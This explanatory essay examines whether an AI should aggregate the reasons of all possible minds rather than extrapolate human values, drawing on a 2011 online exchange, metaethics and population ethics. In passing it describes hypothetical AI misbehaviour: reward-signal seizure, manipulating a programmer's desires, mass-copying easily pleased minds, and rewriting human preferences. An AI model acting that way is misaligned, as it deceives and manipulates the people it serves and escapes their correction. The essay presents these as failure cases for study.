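# Should an AI maximise a utility function built from the reasons of all possible minds rather than from human values?

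## What was proposed, and as an alternative to what?

Friendly AI is a term from the early 2000s for an artificial intelligence that stays benevolent towards people however capable it becomes. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), who used "Friendly" to mean "benevolent" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. The term doesn't specify what such a machine should aim at. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that it should aim at what human beings would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser, a writer on philosophy who had taken up the subject about six months earlier, asked whether human wishes were the right source at all. He suggested that the machine might need to take account of every reason for action that exists, whichever creature has it. A commenter then extended the idea to all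 possible minds, proposing a single utility function that covers their preferences.

### Utility functions and possible minds

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot assigns 1 to the parcel arriving today, 0.6 to it arriving tomorrow and 0 to it never arriving. The robot can take a fast road, with a 70% chance of delivering the parcel today and a 30% chance of losing it, or a slow road that is certain to get it there tomorrow.

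Maximising a utility function means choosing the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the outcomes' numbers, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. The fast road scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 and the slow road 0.6, so the robot takes the fast road. If the designer had given "tomorrow" 0.8, the robot would take the slow road, even though the order of the three outcomes would be the same. The numbers therefore represent the strength of preferences as well as their order. Their scale is arbitrary, because the robot would make the same choices with 10, 6 and 0 as with 1, 0.6 and 0.

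*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes a hypothetical future system whose utility function assigns value to states of affairs in the world. It contrasts this system with reinforcement learning agents, which only maximise a reward signal and may end up seizing control of that signal.

A possible mind is any agent that could exist, which writers usually take to mean any agent that a computer program could implement. This includes many agents unlike anything on Earth. If each mind has a utility function, a weighted sum of those functions gives a universal utility function. The sum is not well defined until someone specifies which minds it includes and how much weight each one gets.

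### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) distinguishes a person's decision from their volition, using the example of a man called Fred who wants a diamond. The diamond is in box B, but Fred guesses wrongly and asks for box A. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have asked for box B had he known where the diamond was. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him get the diamond.

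When a person lacks only one fact, the step from decision to volition is so short that people hardly notice it. Other cases need longer steps. Fred might plan to murder Steve and say it is because Steve hurts people, when the real reason is that Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Extrapolating here means using a detailed model of someone's mind to predict what they would want after such changes. Nobody had a program that could do this. Yudkowsky wrote of "something complicated" that takes in a brain state and puts out a volition. He warned that the label "extrapolate" guarantees nothing, since it could equally be applied to imagining a potted plant in Fred's place and decoding the way its leaves wave.

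Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to humankind. The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agree. The strength and consistency of preferences would count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and self-contradictory preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and settled preference of 10%. Preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. If the predictions become too chaotic, the young AI should call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

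Yudkowsky came to think, within two days of writing this, that the rules about agreement might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt. He treated them instead as features of a world that people might or might not choose. He still saw CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what people would want to replace it with, which could be another procedure, a constitution, or no AI at all.

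One difficulty with having programmers write down what is good for the machine to pursue is how much they would have to write. A utility function can have any number of terms, and Yudkowsky (2007), in *Fake Utility Functions*, argued that human values need a great many. A mother does not derive her love for her daughter from a more basic principle, and the same is true of other human attachments. An AI that had every human value except the wish to run one's own life could produce the world of Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, where robots keep people safe but leave them no liberty. The 2004 essay gives an example in which human drives are numbered U1 to U245 and a list of ten commandments supplies rough copies of the first ten. Even if the copying worked tolerably well, the AI would disregard everything from U11 onwards.

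A list may also contain moral mistakes. Yudkowsky recalled how recently black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and expected later generations to be just as shocked by some practice of his own day, perhaps keeping chimpanzees in cages. A fixed list would preserve such mistakes, whereas a procedure that predicts how people's moral views would develop might correct them. His last reason is that the programmers of the first superintelligence are ordinary people who deserve no larger vote than anyone else, and they avoid deciding humanity's future on their own by referring the question back to humanity.

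These are all arguments against fixed lists, and none gives a reason to prefer human minds to other minds. Muehlhauser's alternative was also a procedure, but it drew on the reasons of all possible minds rather than on human values.

### The exchange of 2011

In his post, Muehlhauser mainly called for more work on metaethics, the study of what moral terms mean and whether there are moral facts. He reasoned that if an AI was going to determine the fate of the galaxy, questions that philosophers had debated for millennia had become urgent. CEV rested on Yudkowsky's own metaethical theory. Muehlhauser argued that too much depended on this theory to rely on one man's judgement, though he did not claim that it was false.

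In the discussion below the post, a reader was trying to work out what Muehlhauser was aiming at, and Muehlhauser offered the alternative as an example of the sort of question he meant. CEV takes extrapolated human values as the source of the AI's utility function. Muehlhauser asked whether programmers should instead have the AI figure out "all the reasons for action that exist" and account for them, whether or not they arise in human brains. He invited readers to imagine five other intelligent species in the galaxy, whose interests would not be served at all when humanity's Friendly AI took over, and asked whether that would be the right thing to do.

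Yudkowsky asked what a reason for action was, and "How would a computer program enumerate them all?" Muehlhauser first answered that philosophers use the phrase for anything that grounds an "ought". Candidates include desires and divine commands. This definition didn't show how a program could list reasons for action, and Yudkowsky repeated his question. Muehlhauser then said that the only reasons he could make sense of were motives, which a program could discover by doing science. As it spread across the galaxy, it would use behavioural psychology and neuroscience to decode the systems that produce intentional actions in the creatures it met, as it would already have done with humans. It would build up a list of motives, with their strengths and the relations between them.

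Another reader sketched a toy version with Pac-Man, the arcade character who eats fruit in a maze and runs from ghosts. An observer who watched enough games could build a model of his moves and infer that he likes fruit and dislikes dying. The observer could then work out what he would do if he knew where all the ghosts were, which would be a CEV for Pac-Man. The example makes it plausible that a program could list the motives of one simple agent. It doesn't address what the program should do when the list also includes the ghosts' motives, and neither did Muehlhauser's survey.

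Yudkowsky's next objection was about the Baby-eaters, an alien species from his own fiction that eats its young. He guessed that many philosophers who speak of reasons for action would deny that the aliens' appetite is a reason to eat babies. Muehlhauser agreed that it was no reason for him. When someone asked whether it was a reason to design an AI that promotes baby-eating among other things, he very much doubted it, even if his own moral theory was correct. (He leaned at the time towards desirism, on which desires are the only reasons for action and good desires are those that tend to fulfil other desires.)

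In that reply he said that he considered CEV the most promising path to Friendly AI, though he was not very confident about any solution. Another critic thought that satisfying every existing reason would be a step in the wrong direction, and Muehlhauser answered that he had listed it as an example of an alternative. The proposal therefore had no advocate when it entered the discussion. This irritated Yudkowsky, who distrusted people who merely raise questions and preferred to settle on an answer and repair it later. He believed that he had already resolved most of the metaethics. In his view, the open problem was how to get an extrapolated volition out of "the giant mess that is a human mind". In 2011 no programmer could have written either CEV or the alternative.

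The phrase "all possible minds" came from a different commenter, who took Muehlhauser's "all the reasons for action that exist" to mean the preferences of every such mind. The commenter doubted that this utility function would be computable, meaning that a program that always finishes could calculate its values to any desired accuracy. The commenter added that for any mind with the utility function U there is another with −U, so the sum might cancel to zero with some choices of weights. The commenter also questioned whether anyone needed the alternative, since Muehlhauser was a human who cared about the five species, and CEV would pick up that kind of concern. A further reply predicted that an AI looking for whatever would move each possible agent would list pointless drives forever, including some that depend on the phase of the moon.

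Muehlhauser's proposal can be read as covering only minds that exist. He wrote of reasons that exist, and the five species trouble the reader because, in the story, they are real and have something to lose. The objections about computability and cancellation concern all possible minds, a much larger population than his scientific survey would have covered.

### What any version has to settle

Anyone who wants to turn the idea into a design must first decide what counts as a reason. If the AI records the motives that creatures have when it finds them, it will give each species the equivalent of Fred's box A. If it extrapolates from those motives, it needs a method that works for minds that may learn and reflect in ways unlike anything human. And if some reasons depend on nobody's desires, the AI may not find them at all by studying brains.

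The designer must also say which minds count. Muehlhauser's survey covers the creatures that the AI encounters, but a designer could add species it never reaches, minds that do not exist yet, or every mind that a program could implement. One commenter in the thread argued that if alien preferences deserve weight at all, the AI could give weight to all possible aliens in advance, conditional on later finding out which of them exist. Another replied that this is mathematically equivalent but would waste computing power by evaluating a vast range of civilisations before observing any.

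The parcel example also shows how much the result depends on the weights. Suppose a rival firm wants the parcel to disappear, and its utilities for delivery today, tomorrow and never are 0, 0.5 and 1. Adding these to the robot's 1, 0.6 and 0 with equal weights gives totals of 1, 1.1 and 1, so delivery tomorrow is best. If the robot's function counts twice, the totals are 2, 1.7 and 1, and delivery today is best. If the weights are equal but the rival's utilities are written as 0, 5 and 10, the rival would still make the same choices, but the totals are 1, 5.6 and 10, and never delivering the parcel is best. Adding up the preferences of different minds therefore requires a normalisation, a way of rescaling utility functions so that the strengths of the preferences can be compared. Muehlhauser's survey would have recorded the strength of every motive, but he did not say on what scale.

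## What is a reason for action, and does one mind's reason bind another?

Muehlhauser's survey would have produced a list of motives. Philosophers dispute whether a motive is a reason for action, and whether one creature's reason gives another creature, or an AI, a reason to act. Someone would have to show that both are true before a programmer could turn such a list into goals for a machine.

### Motives and justifications

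A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is the consideration someone acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. Her motivating reason is the company's profits, which don't count in favour of a Chancellor taxing anything. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so the consideration he acts on is false, and there is no normative reason for the murder.

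From here on, "reason" without an adjective means a normative reason. Having a reason to do something doesn't settle whether to do it. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass a guest is a reason to keep quiet, possibly a stronger one.

An AI that studied Othello's brain could discover the jealousy and false belief that explain why he killed Desdemona, but it wouldn't learn from them whether anything counted in favour of killing her. In his answer to Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser treated a complete list of motives as a complete list of reasons. Few philosophers on either side of the debate would accept that without qualification.

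### Williams's argument and the externalist reply

Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, used the term "subjective motivational set" for a person's desires, loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to approve or disapprove. An internal reason depends on this set, so a person has no internal reason to do something that would serve nothing in it, even after they had thought carefully. An external reason would hold whatever the person wanted.

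Williams's internal reasons differ from raw motives. A man who wants a gin and tonic believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin. He wants to drink what is in the bottle, but Williams denied that he has a reason to, because the desire rests on a false belief. Yudkowsky's Fred, who asks for the wrong box, is in the same position. Deliberation can add reasons as well as remove them. Someone may find a way to combine two aims, or imagine a prospect so vividly that they start or stop wanting it. An AI would therefore have to work out where deliberation could lead each creature. Williams thought that this has no exact answer, because no fixed boundary separates rational thought from inspiration or conversion. He considered this vagueness a merit of his account, but it is a problem for a programmer who needs a definite list of reasons.

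Williams tested the idea of external reasons on Owen Wingrave, a character in a Henry James story whose family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and Williams asked whether the family tradition could still be a reason for him to enlist. He assumed that if something is a reason, someone could act on it, and it would then help to explain the action. The tradition alone can't explain anything Owen does, because he doesn't care about it. Believing that it is a reason might move him, but Williams argued that he would then have to believe, roughly, that anyone who deliberated rationally would come to want to enlist, whatever they had wanted before. But deliberation has to start from some existing motive. If Owen could reason his way to enlisting from motives he already has, he already had an internal reason, and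 if he couldn't, rational deliberation could not lead him to enlist. Williams concluded that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else. He accepted that the family may call Owen inconsiderate, but he called the suggestion that Owen is irrational "bluff".

Externalists can reject this argument's first assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia article on internal and external reasons points out that a reason might explain why an action is worth doing without explaining why anybody did or would do it. T. M. Scanlon and Derek Parfit treat "counting in favour" as a basic idea that nobody can define in other terms, including motivation. On their view, the effect on child obesity could favour the tax even if the Chancellor did not care about children.

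Externalists also argue by analogy with belief. A husband who ignores the evidence of his wife's affair still has reason to believe in it, however much he wants it to be untrue. If reasons for belief can hold regardless of desire, it seems arbitrary to say that reasons for action can't. Internalists can answer that belief aims at truth whereas action aims at satisfying some desire, so the two kinds of reason needn't work the same way.

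Particular cases cause internalists more trouble. Someone who will visit Israel in six months, and will regret not knowing any Hebrew, seems to have a reason to study it now, even if they don't yet care about that future regret. Moral cases are a more serious problem. Most people would say that Hitler's order for genocide was wrong whatever he wanted, and that if it was wrong, there was a reason for him not to give it. These claims can't both be true if he had a reason only when acting on it would serve some desire of his, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) explains. Some internalists accept that morality varies with what people want, or that someone can act wrongly and have no reason to do otherwise, but many philosophers prefer to give up internalism.

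If Williams is right, the AI could in principle find every reason by studying minds and predicting where their deliberation leads. But if Scanlon is right, this method could miss some reasons, possibly the moral ones, even if the AI applied it to every species in the galaxy.

### Reasons that compel every mind, or any mind

One commenter thought Muehlhauser's search would turn up an endless list of pointless drives, such as caring about the number of living cats modulo 241 (the remainder after dividing by 241), or finding out how people want to be treated and doing the opposite. The commenter thought the search would also fail if he narrowed it to reasons that would compel *all* agents, because an AI would find none.

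Yudkowsky had already argued, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, that no argument persuades every mind. There are about 2 to the power of a trillion minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, and a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This count is suggestive at most, since a claim that followed from what it is to be a mind would be true of every mind, however many there were. He also argues that for any mind that accepts an argument, an engineer could build a nearly identical mind that rejects it. If the first mind assents by setting a transistor to +3 volts, the engineer could give the second a hidden mechanism that sets the transistor to −3 volts at that moment.

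This argument is convincing, but it applies to mathematics as much as to morals. An engineer could build a machine that follows a proof about prime numbers and rejects the last line, and the proof would still be valid. Yudkowsky himself concluded that what makes an argument valid can't be its power to persuade every physically possible mind. Scanlon could agree. A consideration can count in favour of an action for everyone even if some minds will never respond to it, so the commenter's first search fails only because it is a search for reasons that *compel* all agents.

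If no argument moves every mind, however, an AI will respond to external reasons only if its builders make it sensitive to them, and the builders must first have some idea how to recognise them. Yudkowsky was especially scathing about people who expect any sufficiently advanced machine to arrive at the true morality unaided.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith made a narrower claim, about rational agents rather than all possible minds. He argued that all such agents would end up with the same desires if they had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires. The grey man is not a counterexample, because a mind whose conclusions he overturns isn't reasoning well. If Smith were right, the choice between human values and the values of all rational minds would hardly matter, because an AI could extrapolate from humans or any other rational species and get the same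 answer.

There is little reason to count on such convergence. Richard Joyce objected that the desires an agent ends up with depend on the desires it starts with. An agent that wants only to count blades of grass has no conflicting desires to resolve, and more information will only make it better at counting. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, argued that Smith had not adequately justified either his claim that there can be no normative reasons without convergence or his claim that we can be fairly confident of convergence. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, says that his book gave the wrong account of what makes intrinsic desires (desires for things for their own sake) open to criticism, and he now looks for a better one in the nature of agency. On the view he has developed, an ideal agent would want not to interfere with anyone's use of their rational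 capacities. It would be significant if all ideal agents shared this desire, but it falls far short of a complete set of goals, and the grass-counter could ask why it should want to be an ideal agent.

The endless list of arbitrary motives also depends on the assumption that every desire gives a reason. Williams held only that every reason needs a desire or something like one. Philosophers have imagined people who want to drink a saucer of mud, or who feel an urge to turn on every radio they pass, to suggest that some desires give no reason. Scanlon and others think desires seem to provide reasons only because they usually accompany something else, such as enjoyment. An AI that accepted this could strike the cats modulo 241 from its list, but it would need a standard for deciding which objects are worth wanting, and it couldn't get one by observing motives. An internalist may reply that the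 mud-drinker does have a reason, though one so slight that people don't bother to mention it, in which case the list remains endless.

In *Slaves of the Passions*, Mark Schroeder tried to show that even if all reasons come from desires, some of them hold for everybody. In *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010), he calls the book a "possibility proof", meaning that it sets out one defensible version of the theory. He doesn't claim that all agents share any one desire. On his very weak definition, an action promotes a desire if it makes the desired thing more likely than it would be if the agent did nothing. As McPherson explains in *Mark Schroeder's Hypotheticalism* (2012), every possible agent may then have some desire that a given action serves. For instance, learning the truth about one's surroundings helps both an agent who wants to count blades of grass and one who wants to drink mud.

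It is harder to see how this produces moral reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia article doubts that every possible set of desires supports keeping a promise to someone who can't retaliate, or confessing to a crime for which someone else has been convicted. And if keeping the promise slightly serves some desire of each agent, breaking it probably does too, so what the agent should do depends on the weights of the two reasons. Schroeder therefore gave an account of weight on which a reason that everyone has can be weighty whatever anyone desires. Evers argues in *Humean agent-neutral reasons?* that this attempt fails, and McPherson also concludes that Schroeder's account of such reasons doesn't work. If Schroeder were right, Muehlhauser's survey would need weights other than the strengths of each creature's desires, which are what it would have recorded.

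### Desirism and other people's desires

Desirism, the theory Muehlhauser leaned towards in 2011, makes the assumption that Williams didn't. Its originator, Alonzo Fyfe, wrote in *What Should I Do?* (2016) that having a desire is necessary and sufficient for having a reason, though he acknowledged that most philosophers seem to reject the claim that it is sufficient. In his account, to have a reason to do something is to have a desire that doing it will fulfil. Morality then concerns which desires people should encourage in one another. People have reason to promote kindness, which tends to fulfil other desires, and to discourage cruelty, which tends to thwart them.

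A critic in the 2011 discussion objected that the theory gives us no reason to want to fulfil anyone else's desires. Other people's desires are reasons for *them*, and whether we help depends on our own desires. The objection follows from Fyfe's definition. Suppose Ann is in pain and Bob could relieve it. Ann has a reason to want Bob to be kind, and so do Bob's neighbours, who may need his help one day. But if Bob has no desire that helping Ann would fulfil, he has no reason to help her. Desirists can call his indifference bad because it tends to thwart desires, but calling it bad doesn't give him a reason to change. Muehlhauser conceded in the same discussion that much of the theory was a proposal about how to use moral words.

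The five alien species are in Ann's position. They have strong reasons to want humanity to build an AI that serves them, but on a desirist view humans have a reason to build it only if doing so would fulfil some human desire. Once the builders have given the AI a goal of fulfilling everyone's desires, it has an internal reason to pursue that goal, but they can't use that reason to decide whether to give it the goal in the first place. Muehlhauser seems to have seen this difficulty. He said that as an internalist he didn't think he could endorse any form of utilitarianism, since he didn't believe in external reasons to maximise anything.

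Externalism alone does not bind one mind to the desires of another. For that, an externalist has to defend the particular claim that other minds' desires or welfare count for everyone. A utilitarian, for example, can say that whenever an action would make someone better off, everybody who could perform it has a reason to do so. Bob then has a reason to help Ann, and humans have a reason to consider the aliens. Other externalists make no such claim. Jean Hampton held that people have a fundamental reason to do what they themselves desire, and that this reason does not itself depend on desire. That is an external reason, but it gives Bob no reason to help Ann unless doing so serves his own desires.

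### The Babyeaters

Yudkowsky's Babyeaters are a good test of that claim, because most readers would hate to serve their central desire. They appear in *Three Worlds Collide*, a novella he wrote partly to illustrate points about metaethics. In its opening chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, a human crew meets a species of crystalline, insect-like creatures whose ancestors spawned far more young than they could feed. The ancestors survived by penning the young together and eating most of them, and they punished parents who showed mercy. A parent might have a hundred children, of whom one lives. The children have full-sized brains, can talk, and protest as the adults eat them. The species, whose word for "good" literally means eating children, could have used modern technology to alter itself so that each parent had a single child, but it chose not to.

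The adults clearly have a motivating reason. Whether they also have a normative reason is less clear, and Muehlhauser noted that some philosophers would deny that they do. On Williams's account they very probably have one. Fred's wish to murder Steve depended on a hatred that Fred himself condemned, but the Babyeaters' desire doesn't seem to rest on any mistake. They have science and probability theory, they have given up war between tribes, and they know about the alternative. When one of the crew asks whether humans could convince them that they are wrong, the ship's Confessor answers that he doesn't believe it works like that. The story depicts informed agents whose values never converge with ours, but as fiction it can't refute Smith, who would ask whether the Babyeaters have really reasoned as well as possible.

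On an internalist view, the tribe's desire gives the AI a reason to help only if something in the AI's own goals makes it care what the tribe wants. An AI with a universal utility function that counts all existing minds would care, but it would also have to count the children. Suppose each adult spawns a hundred children over its life and the tribe eats ninety-nine of them. Give each of those children's wish to live a strength of 1, and each adult's attachment to the custom a strength of *w*. The custom then contributes *w* − 99 per adult, so the total favours it only if an adult cares more than ninety-nine times as much about the custom as a child cares about staying alive. With most ways of comparing strengths, the AI would side with the children.

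The adults' desire still counts in this calculation, and it would win if it were strong enough. Muehlhauser's doubt about building an AI that promotes baby-eating "among other things" concerns this problem, which he connected with the classical objections to utilitarianism. John McDowell suggested that some moral considerations silence competing ones, so that if an act would take an innocent life, the pleasure of performing it may not count at all. A programmer could imitate silencing by giving the adults' desire no weight whenever it requires a child's death, but someone would have to decide which desires to treat this way, and the function would no longer simply add up what minds want.

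### From reasons to a utility function

A utilitarian can easily turn reasons into utilities. Each effect on someone's welfare is a reason, the size of the effect is the reason's strength, and the total for an outcome is its utility. The same method can handle other reasons if they concern outcomes. Suppose that telling the joke produces amusement worth 3 and embarrassment for the guest worth −5. The total is −2, against 0 for silence, so the host should keep quiet.

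The procedure assumes that the strengths of reasons add up, but the Stanford Encyclopedia article on justification and motivation reports that many philosophers doubt this. One friend's offer of a lift is a good reason to go to a party by car, but a second friend's offer adds almost nothing. A utility function can handle such cases by assigning numbers to whole outcomes rather than to separate reasons. Reasons that nobody can compare are harder to represent. Someone may be unable to rank a career in music against one in law, and still be unable to rank them after the law firm adds a hundred pounds to the salary. If the two careers had equal utilities, the extra hundred pounds would make law the better choice. Williams also denied that deciding which of two conflicting aims matters more requires measuring amounts of a single commodity.

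Maximising also removes the difference between what an agent must do and what would be admirable but optional. People ordinarily think they may sometimes settle for an option that is good enough, but a maximiser has to take the best one.

A constraint, such as a reason not to lie, is harder to preserve. A participant in the 2011 discussion described someone who tries to increase total welfare and hates lying to do it, but doesn't think that a lie makes the world worse. To express this as a utility function, the participant suggested subtracting an amount for each lie the person would have to tell. If the amount is 10, the person will lie whenever the lie adds more than 10 to total welfare. Raising the amount to 1,000 only raises the threshold for lying, and someone who regards honesty as a constraint isn't setting a threshold. If the amount is infinite, every action with even a one-in-a-million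 chance of leading to a lie has an expected utility of minus infinity, so the function can't rank one such action above another.

Adding the functions of several minds makes matters worse. Suppose five people each refuse to lie, and each person's function subtracts 10 for every lie that person tells and nothing for anyone else's. The sum subtracts 10 for every lie told by any of the five. An AI that maximised this sum would lie to stop one of them from lying, because the sum includes no penalty for the AI's own lies. If the programmers add a penalty of 10 for each of those, the AI will still tell one lie to prevent two. It now has the goal of reducing the total number of lies, although each of the five had only a reason not to lie themselves.

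## Which minds would count: existing, future or merely possible ones?

The designers of an AI that adds up what minds want have to decide which minds to include. They might include only the minds that exist now. They might add minds the AI hasn't found and minds that will exist later, multiplying each one's weight by the probability that it exists or will exist. Or they might give weight to every mind that could exist, whether or not it ever does.

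Muehlhauser's phrase "all the reasons for action that exist" fits existing minds best, since a creature that never lives has no motives to survey. The worries about computability and cancellation are much weaker for a function limited to existing minds. Working out what every creature in the galaxy wants would be extremely hard, but the list would at least be finite. And although every possible mind has a possible opposite, there is no reason to expect that every species in the galaxy has an existing counterpart with exactly the opposite wishes.

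*Against Person Affecting Views* (2009) proposes that reasons that exist must come from things that exist, and hold on behalf of those things, but may still refer to the welfare of merely possible people. If nobody creates a happy person, that person doesn't exist to regret it. The loss falls on the world as a whole, which does exist. On this view, an AI could have a reason to create happy minds, but it couldn't find that reason by studying the motives of the creatures it met.

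### Aliens that the AI has not met

In 2011, one commenter proposed giving possible aliens weight before the AI meets them, on condition that they turn out to exist. Suppose an AI could dismantle a distant planet for materials worth 2 units to humanity, but there is a 10% chance that the planet has inhabitants, who would lose 50. An AI that counts only the minds it has met will go ahead, while one that also counts probable minds will subtract the expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5 from 2, get −3, and leave the planet alone. If checking for inhabitants would use up 1 unit, the second AI should check, because a 90% chance of finding nobody and gaining 2 gives an expected net gain of 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, compared with 0 for leaving the planet alone.

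Conditional weighting is a way of acting under uncertainty about who exists, so someone who cares only about existing minds can accept it. It differs from counting all possible minds, because a planet's possible inhabitants lose their weight once the AI learns that the planet is empty. A function that covered all possible minds would still include them, and the AI might spare the empty planet because they would have wanted it to.

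Another commenter replied that this would waste computing power, which is a good objection to doing the calculation in detail. But the AI can't always wait until it finds inhabitants, because dismantling the planet might kill them before it knew they were there. To decide whether to dismantle it, the AI needs only rough estimates of the probability that the planet is inhabited and of the harm, not a description of every possible civilisation.

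A third participant would count probable aliens if there were grounds for estimating how likely they were to have a particular interest, but would give no weight to "the posited interests of counterfactual entities". The same participant admitted that the line between the two is hard to specify. It is clear enough on the distant planet, where the inhabitants either exist or don't and the AI merely lacks the information. It is much less clear when the AI's own decision determines who will exist. If the AI is considering whether to found a colony of new minds, for example, the probability that the colonists will exist depends on what it decides, so observation can't settle the question.

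### People who might have existed

*A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* defines moral actualism, a position in population ethics, as the view that only the rights and welfare of people who have existed, do exist or will exist give us moral reasons. Gustafsson (2024) reports in *The Need for Merely Possible People* that the philosopher W. V. Quine took this position. An actualist AI would protect next century's children from pollution, but it would give no weight to anyone who never exists.

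A common intuition about having children supports actualism. Spencer, in *The Procreative Asymmetry and the Impossibility of Elusive Permission*, imagines that we could create a happy person, Joy, by pressing a button, without affecting anyone else. Most people think we do nothing wrong if we don't press it. Actualists can explain why. If we never create Joy, our choice isn't worse for any actual person.

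The same reasoning goes wrong with Misery, whose life would be wretched. If we don't create her, she isn't actual either, so her suffering doesn't count and creating her would have been permissible. If we do create her, she is actual and we have acted wrongly. And if we must create either Misery or someone even more miserable, actualism implies that we ought to have created whichever one we didn't. Spencer repairs the theory by ruling out permissions that disappear when someone acts on them. Cohen (2020), in *An actualist explanation of the procreation asymmetry*, argues instead that someone who doesn't know which world is actual should go by what they expect. If they create a miserable child, they should expect actual people to be worse off than they could have been.

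Gustafsson found a further problem for actualism that arises in sequences of choices, and so matters for a machine that plans ahead. An agent can stop now, so that only Alice exists, with a well-being of 2, or continue to a second choice. One option there gives Alice 1 and creates Bob with 7, and the other gives Alice 3 and creates nobody. Gustafsson stipulates that the agent would create Bob if it got that far. Bob would then be actual, and an actualist who adds up well-being would approve, since 8 is more than 3. But the agent foresees this at the start and in fact stops. Bob therefore never exists, so only Alice counts, and the actualist approves of stopping because she gets 2 rather than the 1 she would get if the agent continued. Yet Alice could have had 3, still without Bob being created.

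*Voices from another world* (Hare, 2007) also rejects actualism. Hare writes that we must sometimes ask how somebody else would have fared in a person's place, even if that other person never exists. Suppose an AI is building a caretaker for a space station and can choose between two designs, each of which would be a different individual. The first would have a mildly pleasant life and the second a delightful one. If the AI builds the first, it makes no actual person worse off, but it still makes things worse for "the station's caretaker", whoever that turns out to be. *What is Moral Actualism* (Bax, 2023) tries to defend actualism against Hare by counting only people who exist now. An AI that followed this rule would have no reason to keep the Earth habitable for people born after its launch, unless people already alive cared about them.

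Hare gives some importance to people who would have existed if an agent had chosen differently, but none to minds that no available choice would create. *Mistakes with nonexistent people* makes this distinction explicitly, and treats everyone who won't exist under any of our choices as irrelevant. A utility function over all possible minds would count them too, including a mind whose only wish is for Saturn to be green. One can think it would be good to create this mind and please it without thinking that an AI should paint Saturn while the mind doesn't exist, since nobody would enjoy the result or even know about it. Anyone who wants all possible minds to count has to explain why the preferences of nonexistent minds about our world matter, and the usual arguments for creating happy people don't explain this.

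### Minds that are easy to please

Counting only existing minds avoids this difficulty but raises another, because an AI can change what those minds want. One reader questioned Muehlhauser about this problem in desirism, which tells people to shape malleable desires so that they tend to fulfil other desires. A superintelligent AI could change any desire on Earth, but might be unable to change those of powerful AIs built by aliens. The reader hoped desirism didn't imply that the AI should alter humans to suit the aliens. Muehlhauser replied that desirism was meant to explain human moral concepts such as negligence and excuse, and that its basic principles might have quite different implications for AI. He didn't yet know what his own views implied.

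Yudkowsky had described a simpler case in *Morality as Fixed Computation*. A programmer tells an AI to do what the programmer wants, and the AI's utility function gives more points per unit for things the programmer wants strongly than for things the programmer wants weakly. If the weakly wanted thing is hard to get, the AI will make the programmer strongly want something plentiful, such as iron atoms, and supply that. Capping the points doesn't help, because the AI will still prefer the programmer to want something it is certain it can provide. The designers also can't forbid the AI to change the programmer in any way, because even a conversation would change the programmer.

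An AI can also create new minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that anyone with enough hardware could copy a digital mind quickly and exactly. Its designers could give it preferences that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish for there to be at least fourteen stars or for someone to press a particular red button at least once.

Suppose ten minds exist, and each one's satisfaction runs from 0 to 1. The AI can use its resources to bring each of them to 0.9, for a total of 9. Or it can use most of the resources to make a million copies of a mind that wants only a red button pressed, and then press it. The ten original minds fall to 0.1, but the total rises to 10 × 0.1 + 1,000,000 × 1 = 1,000,001. Maximising the average instead of the total leads to the same choice, because the average rises from 0.9 to about 0.99999. The designers could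 give each copy less weight than an original mind, but an AI maximising the total would still make the copies unless each counted for less than eight millionths as much.

Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because all the minds in the example already use the same scale and no copy has an unusually strong preference. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans, one by being individually better at turning resources into well-being and the other by sheer number. Methods that give every mind an equal say can largely stop a single mind from dominating, but they don't stop a large number of minds from doing so together.

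The answer also depends on where the scale has its zero. Subtracting 1 from everyone's utilities changes none of the AI's choices if the population is fixed, but it can reverse them if the population can vary. If satisfaction runs from −1 to 0, bringing the ten to their best level gives 10 × (−0.1) = −1, while making the copies gives 10 × (−0.9) + 0 = −9, so the AI won't make them. But if it stops counting minds once they are dead, it does best by killing all ten, since an empty world scores 0. The designers must therefore decide how satisfied a new mind has to be before its existence counts as an improvement, and they can't infer that from any mind's preferences between outcomes in which it exists.

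Actualism doesn't settle the matter either. On the earlier scale from 0 to 1, if the AI doesn't make the copies, only the ten are actual, and for them 9 is better than 1. If it does make them, the copies are actual too, and 1,000,001 is better than 9. Whichever it does is therefore right according to actualism. The AI could also raise the score much more easily by changing the ten so that they want only the button pressed. One press would then give a total of 10. Most people would strongly object to such a change beforehand, but a function based only on the desires they have afterwards would leave that objection out.

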